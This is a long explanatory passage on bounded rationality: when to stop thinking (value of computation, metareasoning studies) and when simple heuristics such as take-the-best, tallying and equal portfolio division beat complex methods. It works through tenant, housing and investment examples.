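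The obvious way to decide when to stop is to ask, before each check, whether it would be worth more than it costs. For the tenant, one check is worth 0 and costs 0.5, so she makes none.

But two checks can give her a reason to switch to flat B, even though one can't. If both results are "no tram", which happens 24 percent of the time, the probability of the tram falls to 0.4 and the value of flat A to 50. Switching to B then gains her 5, so the pair of checks is worth 0.24 × 5 = 1.2. She can save effort by doing the second check only if the first result is "no tram", because if the first is "tram", a second result of "no tram" would only return the probability to 0.6.

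| Plan | Average gain | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One check | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Two checks, whatever happens | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Second check only if the first says "no tram" | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Best plan | 2.31 | 1.42 | 0.88 |

Under the best plan, she keeps checking until "tram" verdicts outnumber "no tram" verdicts by one, or "no tram" verdicts outnumber "tram" verdicts by three. She uses fewer than three checks on average, but she can go on much longer if the verdicts keep alternating, and about one time in forty she needs more than ten. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to show that the number of computations may have no upper limit, even though the average always has one.

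They also prove that further thinking is right whenever the one-step rule calls for it, but the rule may stop too early. In one of their tests, with 25 options, the rule quickly reached a point where no single computation could change the choice, so its results stopped improving even when the penalty for further computation was very small.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) points out that the rule works when each piece of thinking helps less than the one before. In that case, if the first check isn't worth making, later ones aren't either. The tenant's problem doesn't meet this condition, because her first check gains nothing and her second gains 1.2.

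Even so, the rule can be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine.

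### Choosing what to think about

The tenant's checks are all alike, so she only has to decide when to stop. Usually people also have to decide what to think about. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot that can dig at one of three sites or stay where it is. Staying is worth 1, and the robot has five units of time for tests.

| Site | Value if the metal is there | Chance that it is there | Test |
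|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 5 | 1/8 | 2 units, right 14 times in 15 |
| B (silver) | 3 | 1/2 | 3 units, always right |
| C (copper) | 2 | 1/2 | 2 units, always right |

Without any test, the robot's best option is to dig at site B, which is worth 1.5. The best plan, worth about 2.28, is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because copper would be worth less than the silver it has already found. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. So the value of a test depends on what the robot could do instead.

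Hay and colleagues show that adding an option whose value is already known can change which option to examine first. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and a second, safer option is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the exact value of either reduces the chooser's utility by 0.2. With only these two, the chooser should examine the gamble first. With a third option known to be worth 1, the chooser should start with the second option, because if it turns out to be worth only 0.25, the chooser can take the third instead.

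In Weitzman's search problem, Pandora can score each box without considering the others, because she can keep only rewards from boxes she has opened. A person thinking about a decision can choose an option without examining it first, so simple scores of this kind no longer work in general.

Allocating time between several problems raises a similar difficulty. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because computing for the third city produces savings only after many hours.

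Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is *NP-complete*, and that choosing which of several options to evaluate is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a fast general method for problems of either kind, and the time that known exact methods need can increase extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The first problem becomes easy if every hour of computing saves no more than the hour before. They doubt that this condition usually holds for an algorithm's whole run, because many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves.

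### When planning the thinking costs too much

These results suggest that working out how to think can take more effort than the original decision. Particular cases can still have good solutions, such as the tenant's best plan, which took a few lines of algebra.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studies how long a machine should plan when the world keeps changing as it thinks, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Lin calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", even though it is at most "polynomially harder" than the planning itself and polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth. It takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem, and the rover may have to solve that problem completely just to describe the choice between thinking and acting. The proof of the polynomial bound also assumes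 that the rover knows in advance how its planning program will proceed.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes a related objection, that metareasoning takes into account the effort of evaluating a course of action but not the effort of the metareasoning itself. Including that effort too leads towards the regress problem.

In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a master's thesis supervised by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, Can Eren Sezener argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none when the underlying reasoner is good, because the reasoner would reach the same solution with less computation on its own. Some metareasoning can still be better than either extreme.

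The thesis compares this with three ways of training a neural network. Changing the network's settings at random takes little computation but works badly. Newton's method chooses each change very carefully but takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent makes rough but useful changes, and often does best because it can make many of them with the computation needed for one careful change. This analogy doesn't measure metareasoning, but Sezener also built search programs that roughly estimate the value of computation. In two test environments, one of them the puzzle peg solitaire, these programs did about as well as the best alternative or better.

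### Rough estimates that work

Lin's approximation is a one-step rule that assumes the machine will never think again after the current step. The machine repeats the estimate at every step, so it can keep thinking as long as each next step looks worthwhile. Repeating the estimate doesn't help the tenant, because her first estimate already favors stopping.

Hay and colleagues look further ahead. Their *blinkered* rule allows for any number of computations about one option but assumes that the chooser will do none about the others. The tenant's checks all concern flat A, so this rule would lead her to the best plan. It did better than all the rival rules in the test with 25 options.

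For the board game Go, they used an even rougher estimate. Go programs of the time chose a move by simulating thousands of games from the current position. A popular method, UCT, chose what to simulate as if each simulation were a pull of a slot machine, which wins or loses real money. But losing a simulated game does no more harm than winning one, so a program need not avoid simulating a move just because it looks bad. UCT also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

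Their alternative calculates an upper limit on the value of another simulation and stops when that limit falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the leading move has won 70 percent of its simulated games and the next best has won 50 percent. After 100 simulations of each move, the limit is about 4 in 100,000 per simulation. After 200 of each, it is below 1 in 10 million. They used a threshold of one in a million, so the program would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

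The program differed from the ordinary UCT version only in how it chose which first move to simulate and when it stopped. It saved unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the ordinary version. The designers used trial games to set the stopping threshold, so they did most of the metareasoning before play began. During play, the program follows a stopping rule that is simple but still depends on how close the moves are in estimated value.

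Callaway and colleagues go further and let a machine learn how to estimate the value of computation. Calculating it exactly is too hard, but it lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is the value of stopping after a single computation, and the other is the value of perfect information. Their method mixes the two:

$$\text{estimate} = w_1\times\text{one-step value} + w_2\times\text{perfect-information value} - w_3\times\text{cost}$$

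For larger problems, the method adds the value of perfect information about only the matters a given computation concerns. The machine tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps those that give the best results after a deduction for the amount of thinking.

For the tenant, weights of 0.94, 0.06 and 1 would be enough to reproduce her best plan exactly. At the start, the one-step value is 0 and perfect information is worth 10, so the estimate is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and she begins checking. After one encouraging verdict, perfect information is worth only 7.7, so the estimate falls just below zero and she stops.

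Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem: when to stop gathering evidence for a yes-or-no prediction, how to divide thinking between two to five options, and how to plan several steps ahead. On the first, it scored at most 5.2 percent below the best possible plan and about 20 percent above the one-step rule on average. For the second, the average scores, after subtracting the cost of thinking, were:

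| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 0.660 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 |
| Learned estimate | 0.654 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| Standard deep-learning method | 0.58 |
| Always think as much as possible | 0.20 |

In the planning problems, stopping too early lowered the score much less than never stopping early. The learned estimate scored 0.39 per step and the one-step rule 0.31, while thinking as much as possible scored −1.74. This gap depends on the penalty for each computation. When the penalty was very small, thinking as much as possible did about as well as the learned estimate in the second problem.

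These scores don't account for the computation that metareasoning itself takes, so Callaway and colleagues also ran a test that does. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. A weather simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard costs 20. Before any simulation, each city has a 10 percent chance of being hit hard, so leaving people there has an expected cost of 2, and the manager should evacuate.

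As with the tenant's checks, running one simulation has no value, but running two does. One reassuring result lowers the chance to 5 percent and the expected loss of staying to 1, the same as evacuating. A second lowers the loss to about 0.67, which makes staying the better choice.

The program took a few thousandths of a second to choose the next simulation. To be safe, Callaway and colleagues counted this as several seconds, which left time for at most one fewer simulation. The program still led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, especially with 30 cities. But the scenario is hypothetical, and an even spread is a weak baseline. They also didn't count the time spent training the program, which is fair only if the manager will use it many times.

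A more basic limitation is that the method requires an accurate model of the machine's own thinking. The tenant needs an accurate model of her thinking too, since her plan assumes that each check is right 60 percent of the time. Suppose her checks are really no better than a coin toss. If she follows the same plan, she loses 1.5 on average from doing three checks on average. She also switches to flat B for no good reason a quarter of the time, which loses her another 1.25 on average. Her total loss is 2.75, about three times what she would have gained from the plan if her checks had been right 60 percent of the time.

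### When the problem doesn't fit in one's head

All these methods assume that a person can think more by putting in more time or effort. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, propose a different limit. In their model, people can store any number of facts but combine only a few at once. They also have no prior probabilities, so they can't calculate how much a thought is likely to be worth.

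Their example is Mr. Green, who has a $400,000 gain on an asset and has to decide whether to sell it this year or next. He earns $100,000 this year and will earn $200,000 next year. His ordinary tax is 30 percent of his income plus 15 percent of the gain. An alternative minimum tax is 25 percent of the amount by which his income and gain together exceed $100,000, and each year he pays whichever tax is larger. He has all the facts he needs to work out that he should wait, which would make his total tax over the two years $155,000 instead of $160,000. But few people could see this by reading the rules. He might notice that the ordinary tax on the gain is 15 percent in either year, conclude that the timing makes no difference, and sell now.

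To find this year's tax bill if he sells now, Mr. Green has to combine ten facts. If he can handle five at once, he can do it in four steps, carrying forward results such as "the ordinary tax is $90,000". If he can handle only three, he can't do it at all using just the concepts he started with. With three more concepts, such as "the amount subject to the minimum tax", he can do it in seven steps.

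The two theories lead to different advice. If the only problem is that thinking takes time and effort, Mr. Green should do more of it when more money is at stake. If the problem exceeds his capacity, extra time may not help, but a worksheet that breaks the calculation into smaller steps will. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a similar example. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by using a huge table. The fastest people need about 50 moves, but their methods have intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and fit in a short booklet.

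Akerlof and colleagues plausibly explain why someone with all the facts may reach no conclusion and put off the decision. Their model explains satisficing and several known biases, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the model against theories in which thinking takes effort. The model also doesn't specify which thought comes to mind next. It describes which conclusions Mr. Green can reach, but not whether they are worth the effort. He can consider both by first breaking the problem into manageable steps and then asking whether those steps are worth taking.

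### Knowing when to stop

The tenant can get most of the benefit of the theory without solving a metalevel decision process:

1. She estimates the most that further thought could be worth, by multiplying the chance that her favourite is the wrong choice by what she would lose if it were. For flat A this is 0.4 × 25 = 10. If the smallest useful piece of thinking would cost more than that, she chooses now.
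2. She looks for a result, or a combination of results, that would make her switch. If she can't think of one that she could realistically get in the time she has, she chooses now.
3. She compares the value of the smallest such combination with its cost. For her, this means comparing two checks with none, instead of one check with none.
4. She starts, and repeats these steps with her new beliefs after each result. She also sets a limit on the total beforehand.

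Limiting her to at most six checks lowers the value of her best plan only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.79, and keeps her from getting stuck in a long run of conflicting verdicts. The limit also protects her if her checks are less reliable than she thinks.

The tenant should also consider what else she could do with the time she spends thinking. She may have a job application to finish this evening. Similarly, a chess player who spends ten minutes on this move has ten fewer for the rest of the game, and the same constraint applied to the Go program that saved simulations for later moves.

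Sezener mentions recklessness as a possible result of thinking too little, and "analysis-paralysis" and rumination as possible results of thinking too much. One sign that the tenant is thinking too much is that she continues when she can no longer say what would change her mind. Another is that she rereads the same document and counts it as a second check. Her two checks were worth 1.2 only because they were independent, and a second reading that is bound to agree with the first adds nothing.

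When the flats seem almost equal, the value of more thought depends on how sure she is of their worth, though she may also be tempted to think longest in all such cases. If she is confident that both are worth about 55, it hardly matters which she takes, and she could toss a coin. If either could turn out much better than the other, more thought may be very valuable. The first step of the procedure separates these cases, because the loss from a wrong choice is small in the first and large in the second.

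Thinking too little is harder to notice, because she may never learn what a few more checks would have shown. She may have stopped too early if she stopped only because the next check looked useless, without asking what two or three together might do. If half an hour with the documents would have revealed many of her past unpleasant surprises, she should usually think for longer. A single bad flat is weaker evidence, since even the best plan will sometimes end with her signing for flat A and the tram never coming.

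## Using a simple rule instead of the full calculation

Even if the tenant knows when to stop thinking, she still has to choose how to combine what she knows. She could weigh every fact she has about the two flats, or follow a simple rule, such as taking whichever flat faces away from the street. There are three arguments for using a simple rule, and each needs different evidence.

According to the *effort argument*, the full calculation would lead to better choices, but the improvement isn't worth the time and trouble. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, call this the accuracy-effort trade-off and describe it as the conventional justification for heuristics. The hotel guest who satisficed could defend herself this way. The defence is weaker the less accurate the rule is compared with the full calculation, and experts have tended to guess that it is much less accurate.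 The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1993 that rules which compare options on one attribute at a time "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness", though Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the two hadn't run such a test.

The *ability argument* is that nobody can do the full calculation, however patient they are. Savage said this of planning a whole game of chess in advance. He also worried, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that his theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to work out the digit first. Everyday evidence can also make the calculation too hard. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued in 1996 that Bayes' theorem soon becomes unmanageable for ordinary minds when they have many overlapping pieces of evidence. But the ability argument doesn't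 show that any particular rule is good. People could instead do a rough calculation, as chess programs do, and this may work better than a simple rule.

The *accuracy argument* is that a simple rule can give better answers than a complex method even when thinking takes no effort and the complex method is feasible. Gigerenzer and Brighton call such cases *less-is-more effects*. A faster computer would weaken the effort argument but not this one, because the problem is a shortage of data. The accuracy argument seems to contradict I. J. Good's proof that free information can't do harm on average.

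### Bias and variance

Suppose a housing association wants to predict a flat's yearly heating bill from ten facts about the building, and has records for a few dozen flats. It could use a complex rule, with a separate weight to estimate for each fact, or a simple rule, with a single weight to estimate for all ten. Either rule would have given somewhat different predictions if the records had come from a different few dozen flats.

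The *bias* of a rule is the gap between the truth and its average prediction over all the samples of that size that the association might have had. Its *variance* is how widely the predictions from different samples scatter around their average. The average squared error is then

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is the part that nobody could predict from these facts, such as the effect of a cold winter. It is the same for both rules, so the comparison below leaves it out.

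| | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex rule | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Complex rule, ten times the data | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Simple rule, ten times the data | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

With the present records, the simple rule is better, even though it is the one that is wrong on average. With ten times as many records, the complex rule is much better, because extra data reduces variance but not the simple rule's bias. With *k* times the data, the complex rule's error is 9/*k* and the simple rule's is 4 + 1/*k*. These are equal when *k* is 2, so the association should switch to the complex rule once it has more than twice as many records.

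Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days and then used them to predict the temperature on other days. Curves with more terms fitted the sample better, but a curve of degree 4 predicted best. They also tested an artificial town where they had set the true pattern as a curve of degree 3. Curves of degree 2 are too simple to match this pattern, but they predicted better than curves of degree 10. The degree-10 curves were flexible enough to match the pattern, but they also fitted random variation in the sample.

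### Take-the-best

The heuristic that features most in this debate is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996. People can use it to infer which of two things scores higher on something they can't observe, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The evidence consists of *cues*, facts that may point one way or the other. The *validity* of a cue is how often it points the right way when it differs between the two things:

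$$v = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that differs between the two things.
3. Choose the one that this cue favours, and ignore the other cues. If no cue differs, guess.

Suppose the tenant wants to know whether flat A or flat B will be quieter. She has visited five friends and ranked their flats:

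| Friend's flat, quietest first | Faces a courtyard | Top floor | Thick floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No |
| **Validity** | 5/6 | 3/4 | 4/6 |

In six of the ten possible pairs of flats, only one flat faces a courtyard, and in five of those six it is the quieter one. The courtyard cue fails only for flats 3 and 4, because flat 4 faces a courtyard but is noisier than flat 3.

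Flat A faces a courtyard but isn't on the top floor and has thin floors. Flat B faces the street but is on the top floor and has thick floors. Take-the-best picks flat A because it faces a courtyard, without checking the other two cues. *Tallying*, a heuristic that counts the cues in favor of each option without weighting them by validity, picks flat B by two cues to one.

A fuller calculation converts the validities into odds. The courtyard cue favours A by 5 to 1, while the other two favour B by 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. If the cues' errors are independent, the odds multiply, so B comes out ahead by 6 to 5. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof that take-the-best is optimal for such cues if the odds for each cue are greater than the product of the odds for all later cues. Here 5 is less than 6, so the condition is not quite met.

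All these numbers come from five flats, so they are weak evidence that take-the-best is the worse method. Suppose the tenant had visited flat 3 on a noisier day and ranked it below flat 4. The courtyard cue would then have been right six times out of six, and the thick-floors cue only three times out of six. The odds calculation would have switched to flat A with complete certainty, while take-the-best would still have picked A and tallying B. The stability of these two methods is an example of low variance, but it doesn't show that either is right.

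The tenant can use the answer as a belief in an expected-utility calculation. If she instead used take-the-best to choose the flat, no advantage on the lower-ranked points could make up for a loss on the top one. Choosing this way breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing better and worse prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a non-standard kind of expected value can still represent such choices.

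### Tests on real data

In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and others found that giving every cue equal weight predicted almost as accurately as multiple regression, and sometimes more accurately. Multiple regression is the standard method for estimating a weight for each cue. The tests weren't quite even, because the researchers tested only regression on new cases.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate, using cues such as writing scores. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest, which is called *cross-validation*. Regression fitted the first part well, but take-the-best and tallying predicted the rest more accurately on average. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, against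 7.7 for the other two methods.

When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. But the result partly depends on which method take-the-best is compared with. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the same study, take-the-best performed as well as logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

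In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and a program that builds decision trees. The task was to say which of two cities was larger. Take-the-best matched or beat all the other methods when they learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. However, the researchers tested the methods on all the cities, including those used for learning, which favours methods that memorise. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 using only new cases, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size. He found the same result in most of 20 data sets.

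Gigerenzer and Brighton trace this advantage to the way take-the-best orders its cues. A more careful version recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. In the tenant's table, the courtyard cue leaves four pairs undecided. Among these, the top-floor cue is right in one of the two pairs it decides and the thick-floors cue in two of three, so the careful version puts thick floors second. This accounts for the overlap between cues, but it estimates each validity from only two or three pairs. In the city task, the recalculation lowered accuracy to the level of the complex methods.

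Ignoring the overlap can also be a mistake. Gigerenzer and Brighton built one artificial environment with unrelated cues, each of which outweighed all the later ones together. This environment should suit take-the-best, which had no bias there, but the version that accounts for overlap predicted better. In another environment, every cue agreed with the true ranking but divided it at a different point, as "over 40 square metres" and "over 60 square metres" do for size. Take-the-best predicted better in that one. Variance accounted for almost all the difference in both cases, so a rule's lack of bias doesn't show that it will predict well.

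In other tests, the advantage disappeared as data accumulated. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reused one of the 20 data sets, where the task is to say which of two houses sold for more. Take-the-best did better than regression after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but regression did better after 100. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compared a version of the heuristic with logistic regression on four data sets. The heuristic did better on three, but on the fourth, a large set on car fuel consumption, regression did better at every training size except the smallest.

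Simple rules have also done well in other kinds of prediction. Many retail managers treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive, and this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) says that a Google model with 45 variables, drawn from 50 million search queries, could do worse than a rule based only on the most recent figures. It also reports a comparison of 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 data sets, in which simple models did better than more complex ones. But the researchers who ran the comparison concluded that combining simple statistical models with machine learning might work best.

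### Dividing money equally

The predictions in these tests are only inputs to a choice. In investing, researchers can test a simple rule for making the choice itself. An investor with *N* assets can put 1/*N* of the money into each, as Harry Markowitz did when he divided his own retirement savings equally. He won a Nobel prize for the alternative, which is to estimate each asset's average return, how much its return varies and how it moves with the others, and then calculate the best mix.

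With 25 assets, the calculation needs 350 estimates: 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 figures for how pairs of assets move together. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) used seven sets of monthly returns to compare equal division with 14 models for calculating the mix, including several designed to handle bad estimates. They typically fitted each model to ten years of data, used it to set the mix for the next month, then moved the ten-year period forward a month and repeated the process.

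The researchers scored the results in three ways. The *Sharpe ratio* is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. The *certainty-equivalent return* is the guaranteed return that an investor would find as good as the strategy's uncertain return, so it measures expected utility. The third measure was how much trading each strategy involved. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

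An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), uses two nearly identical assets to show how a small estimation error can produce an absurd mix. Both return 8 percent a year on average and vary by 20 percent, and they almost always move together. The best mix is half of each, which an investor would get by dividing her money equally, without estimating anything. If she instead calculates the mix and estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the result is to put 635 percent of her money into that asset and bet 535 percent against the other. Her average return would still be 8 percent, but it would vary by about 26 percent.

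DeMiguel and colleagues say in the draft that they intend equal division as a benchmark, not a recommendation. They expect calculation to do better when the investor has long records and few assets, and when the best mix is much better than an equal one.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat equal division on every data set, but more strategies beat it on some. These are their monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the six data sets:

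| Strategy | Industries (11 assets) | Company size and value (21 assets) | Size and value with extra factors (24 assets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Markowitz, fitted in hindsight | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Markowitz, on new months | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Lowest variance | 0.21 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Equal risk from each asset | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

On the industry data, Markowitz's method looks more than twice as good as equal division in hindsight but does far worse on new months. On the last data set, it does twice as well as equal division even on new months. An investor who had seen only one of these columns could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the column.

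The strategy in the bottom row gives every asset the same share of the total risk. It beat equal division on all three of these data sets by more than chance would explain, though the gains were mostly small and it did worse on a fourth set. It uses the estimates of risk but ignores the estimates of average return, which are the main source of error according to the 2006 draft. So an investor may do better by ignoring only the least reliable estimates than by ignoring all of them or none.

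### The Bayesian reply

Parpart and colleagues agree that simple rules can beat ordinary regression, but they argue that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. They think it is better to use all the information and give it less weight.

Their argument starts from *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights *w* for the cues *x* so as to minimise

$$\sum (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \theta \sum_i w_i^2$$

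The first part is the error in fitting the past outcomes *y*. The second is a penalty for large weights. If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty represents a prior belief that the weights are small, and θ measures the strength of that belief.

Suppose the chooser also knows the direction of each cue, for example that thick floors never make a flat noisier. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink, and their ratios approach one because the data can hardly move any of them away from the common starting point. Only these ratios matter when comparing two flats, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the chooser is tallying. Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best in a similar way, by combining a prior that suppresses information about how cues overlap with the rule of following the strongest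 single signal.

Tallying and regression are the two ends of a scale, and a chooser can use any point in between. Parpart and colleagues tried many points on this scale with the same 20 data sets, using 10, 20 or 115 comparisons for learning. A prior of medium strength predicted best on every data set at every sample size. The directions of the cues were known in advance in this test, and even regression did better than tallying. Part of regression's weakness in the earlier tests must therefore have come from getting some directions wrong.

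Averaging the predictions of the housing association's two rules can give a smaller error than using either rule alone. If their chance errors are unrelated, giving one third of the weight to the complex rule and two thirds to the simple one produces an error of about 3.2, compared with 5 for the simple rule and 9 for the complex one. Even if the chance errors always go in the same direction, giving the complex rule a quarter of the weight reduces the error to 4.5. With ten times the data and unrelated errors, the best average gives the complex rule 82 percent of the weight and has an error of about 0.7.

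This also removes the apparent conflict with Good's proof. Good assumes that people combine new information correctly with their prior beliefs. Ordinary regression has no prior, so it fits chance patterns in a small sample too closely, and ignoring some of the information can improve it. Someone with the right prior would gain nothing by ignoring information.

But the guarantee holds only according to the person's own probabilities. If her prior is badly wrong, she can expect to do well and still predict worse than someone who tallies. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength of prior for each data set by checking how well each strength predicted the test cases. A person who has to choose a strength beforehand may miss the best one, though she could estimate it from some of her past cases. They also accept that the calculations for intermediate strengths may be too hard for a brain,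 which might use heuristics as an efficient approximation. In that case, the arguments that heuristics save effort and suit people's limited abilities would still apply.

The tests show that simple rules can beat common statistical methods when data is scarce, and that adding complexity can make predictions worse. They don't show that a simple rule beats every other way of using the same information. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) object to treating heuristics as second-best solutions that give up accuracy to save effort. They are right that a rule can both save effort and improve accuracy if the realistic alternative is a complex method with a poor prior, but whether it is depends on what the chooser knows.

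### What the chooser knows about the cues

Binz and colleagues tried to work out which rule suits which kind of knowledge, without putting any heuristic in at the start. They trained a neural network on a large number of small prediction problems. Each had two options with four numerical cues and allowed only ten rounds of learning. The training rewarded accurate predictions but also penalised the network for being complicated:

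$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \beta\times\text{length of the network's description}$$

The researchers then measured how unequal the resulting weights were with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. With four cues, it is 0 when all the weights are equal and 0.75 when one cue has all the weight.

| What the network could rely on | What it learned to do |
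|---|---|
| The order of importance of the cues | Use only the most important cue |
| The direction of each cue | Give all the cues equal weight |
| Neither | Give each cue its own weight |

When the researchers removed the penalty for complexity, the network only leaned towards the heuristics in the early rounds and later combined the cues with different weights. So knowing the order or the direction of the cues wasn't enough to make a heuristic the best policy throughout. The result mostly supports the effort argument, where the effort is the difficulty of storing a complicated method.

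Binz and colleagues also tested people in three experiments. In the first, 28 students predicted the winners of sports contests between aliens. They saw four numbers for each alien, in order of importance, and played 30 tasks of ten rounds each. They were right 68 percent of the time, about as often as the one-cue rule and less often than an ideal learner. Across all three experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic where the theory predicted one.

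Earlier evidence on whether people use such rules was mixed. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people do. According to Binz and colleagues' review, people rely on one reason more often when information takes money, time or memory to obtain. In one study, the choices of 72 percent of participants fitted take-the-best when they had to hold other things in memory, compared with 56 percent when they didn't. When all the information was free and in front of them, few people seemed to use take-the-best. Most of these studies didn't tell participants the order or direction of the cues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

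### Testing a rule on cases held back

The most important condition favouring a simple rule is having few past cases relative to the number of cues. Early work found that tallying did well with ten or fewer cases per cue, when the cues overlapped and when even the best weights explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome. Take-the-best tends to do well when some cues are much more valid than others, and tallying when they are all about equally valid.

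Sometimes the choice of method makes no difference. If the true weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as the full weighted sum. Binz and colleagues cite research that found patterns like this fairly common in real problems.

A chooser usually can't tell from the conditions alone which method will predict best, but an organisation with enough records can test them. The housing association could take 300 past lettings, fit each method to 200 of them, and compare how well the methods predict the other 100. It should include a compromise such as ridge regression, because beating ordinary regression proves little if a better alternative was available. It should set the strength of the ridge penalty using only the 200 lettings.

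The held-back cases have to differ from the training cases in the same way that future cases will. Parpart and colleagues split pairs of houses at random. With 22 houses and 100 training pairs, each house appears in about nine of those pairs, so the test mostly involves houses that were already used in training. This is a fair test for someone who will keep comparing the same houses. The housing association will be comparing new flats, so it should hold back whole flats rather than individual pairs. If conditions change over time, it should hold back the most recent flats, much as DeMiguel and colleagues always tested their models on the following month.

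The association should repeat the test with 25, 50 and 100 lettings to learn from. If the complex method improves relative to the simple rule as the number of lettings grows, the association may want to switch to it in a few years, even if the simple rule does better today.

A small difference in accuracy may be due to luck. Suppose the two methods disagree on 20 of the 100 held-back cases, and the simple rule is right in 12 of these. If the methods were equally good, the simple rule would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The association then has little evidence that the simple rule is more accurate, but can reasonably use it because it takes less work.

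Comparing the methods by their number of mistakes assumes all mistakes are equally serious. If each of the simple rule's 8 mistakes puts a family in a flat they can't afford to heat, and each of the complex method's 12 causes only a small overpayment, the complex method is better. The association should therefore score both methods by the utility of the decisions they lead to.

The tenant has only five flats to learn from, too few to set any aside for testing a rule. A simple rule is a sensible choice for her, because any weights she estimated from so few cases would mostly reflect chance. But she can't check whether the courtyard is the best cue, and her friends' flats give her little reason to be confident that it is. Asking the present tenants of both buildings about noise would help her more than finding a better way to combine the three cues.

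## Choosing among decision strategies

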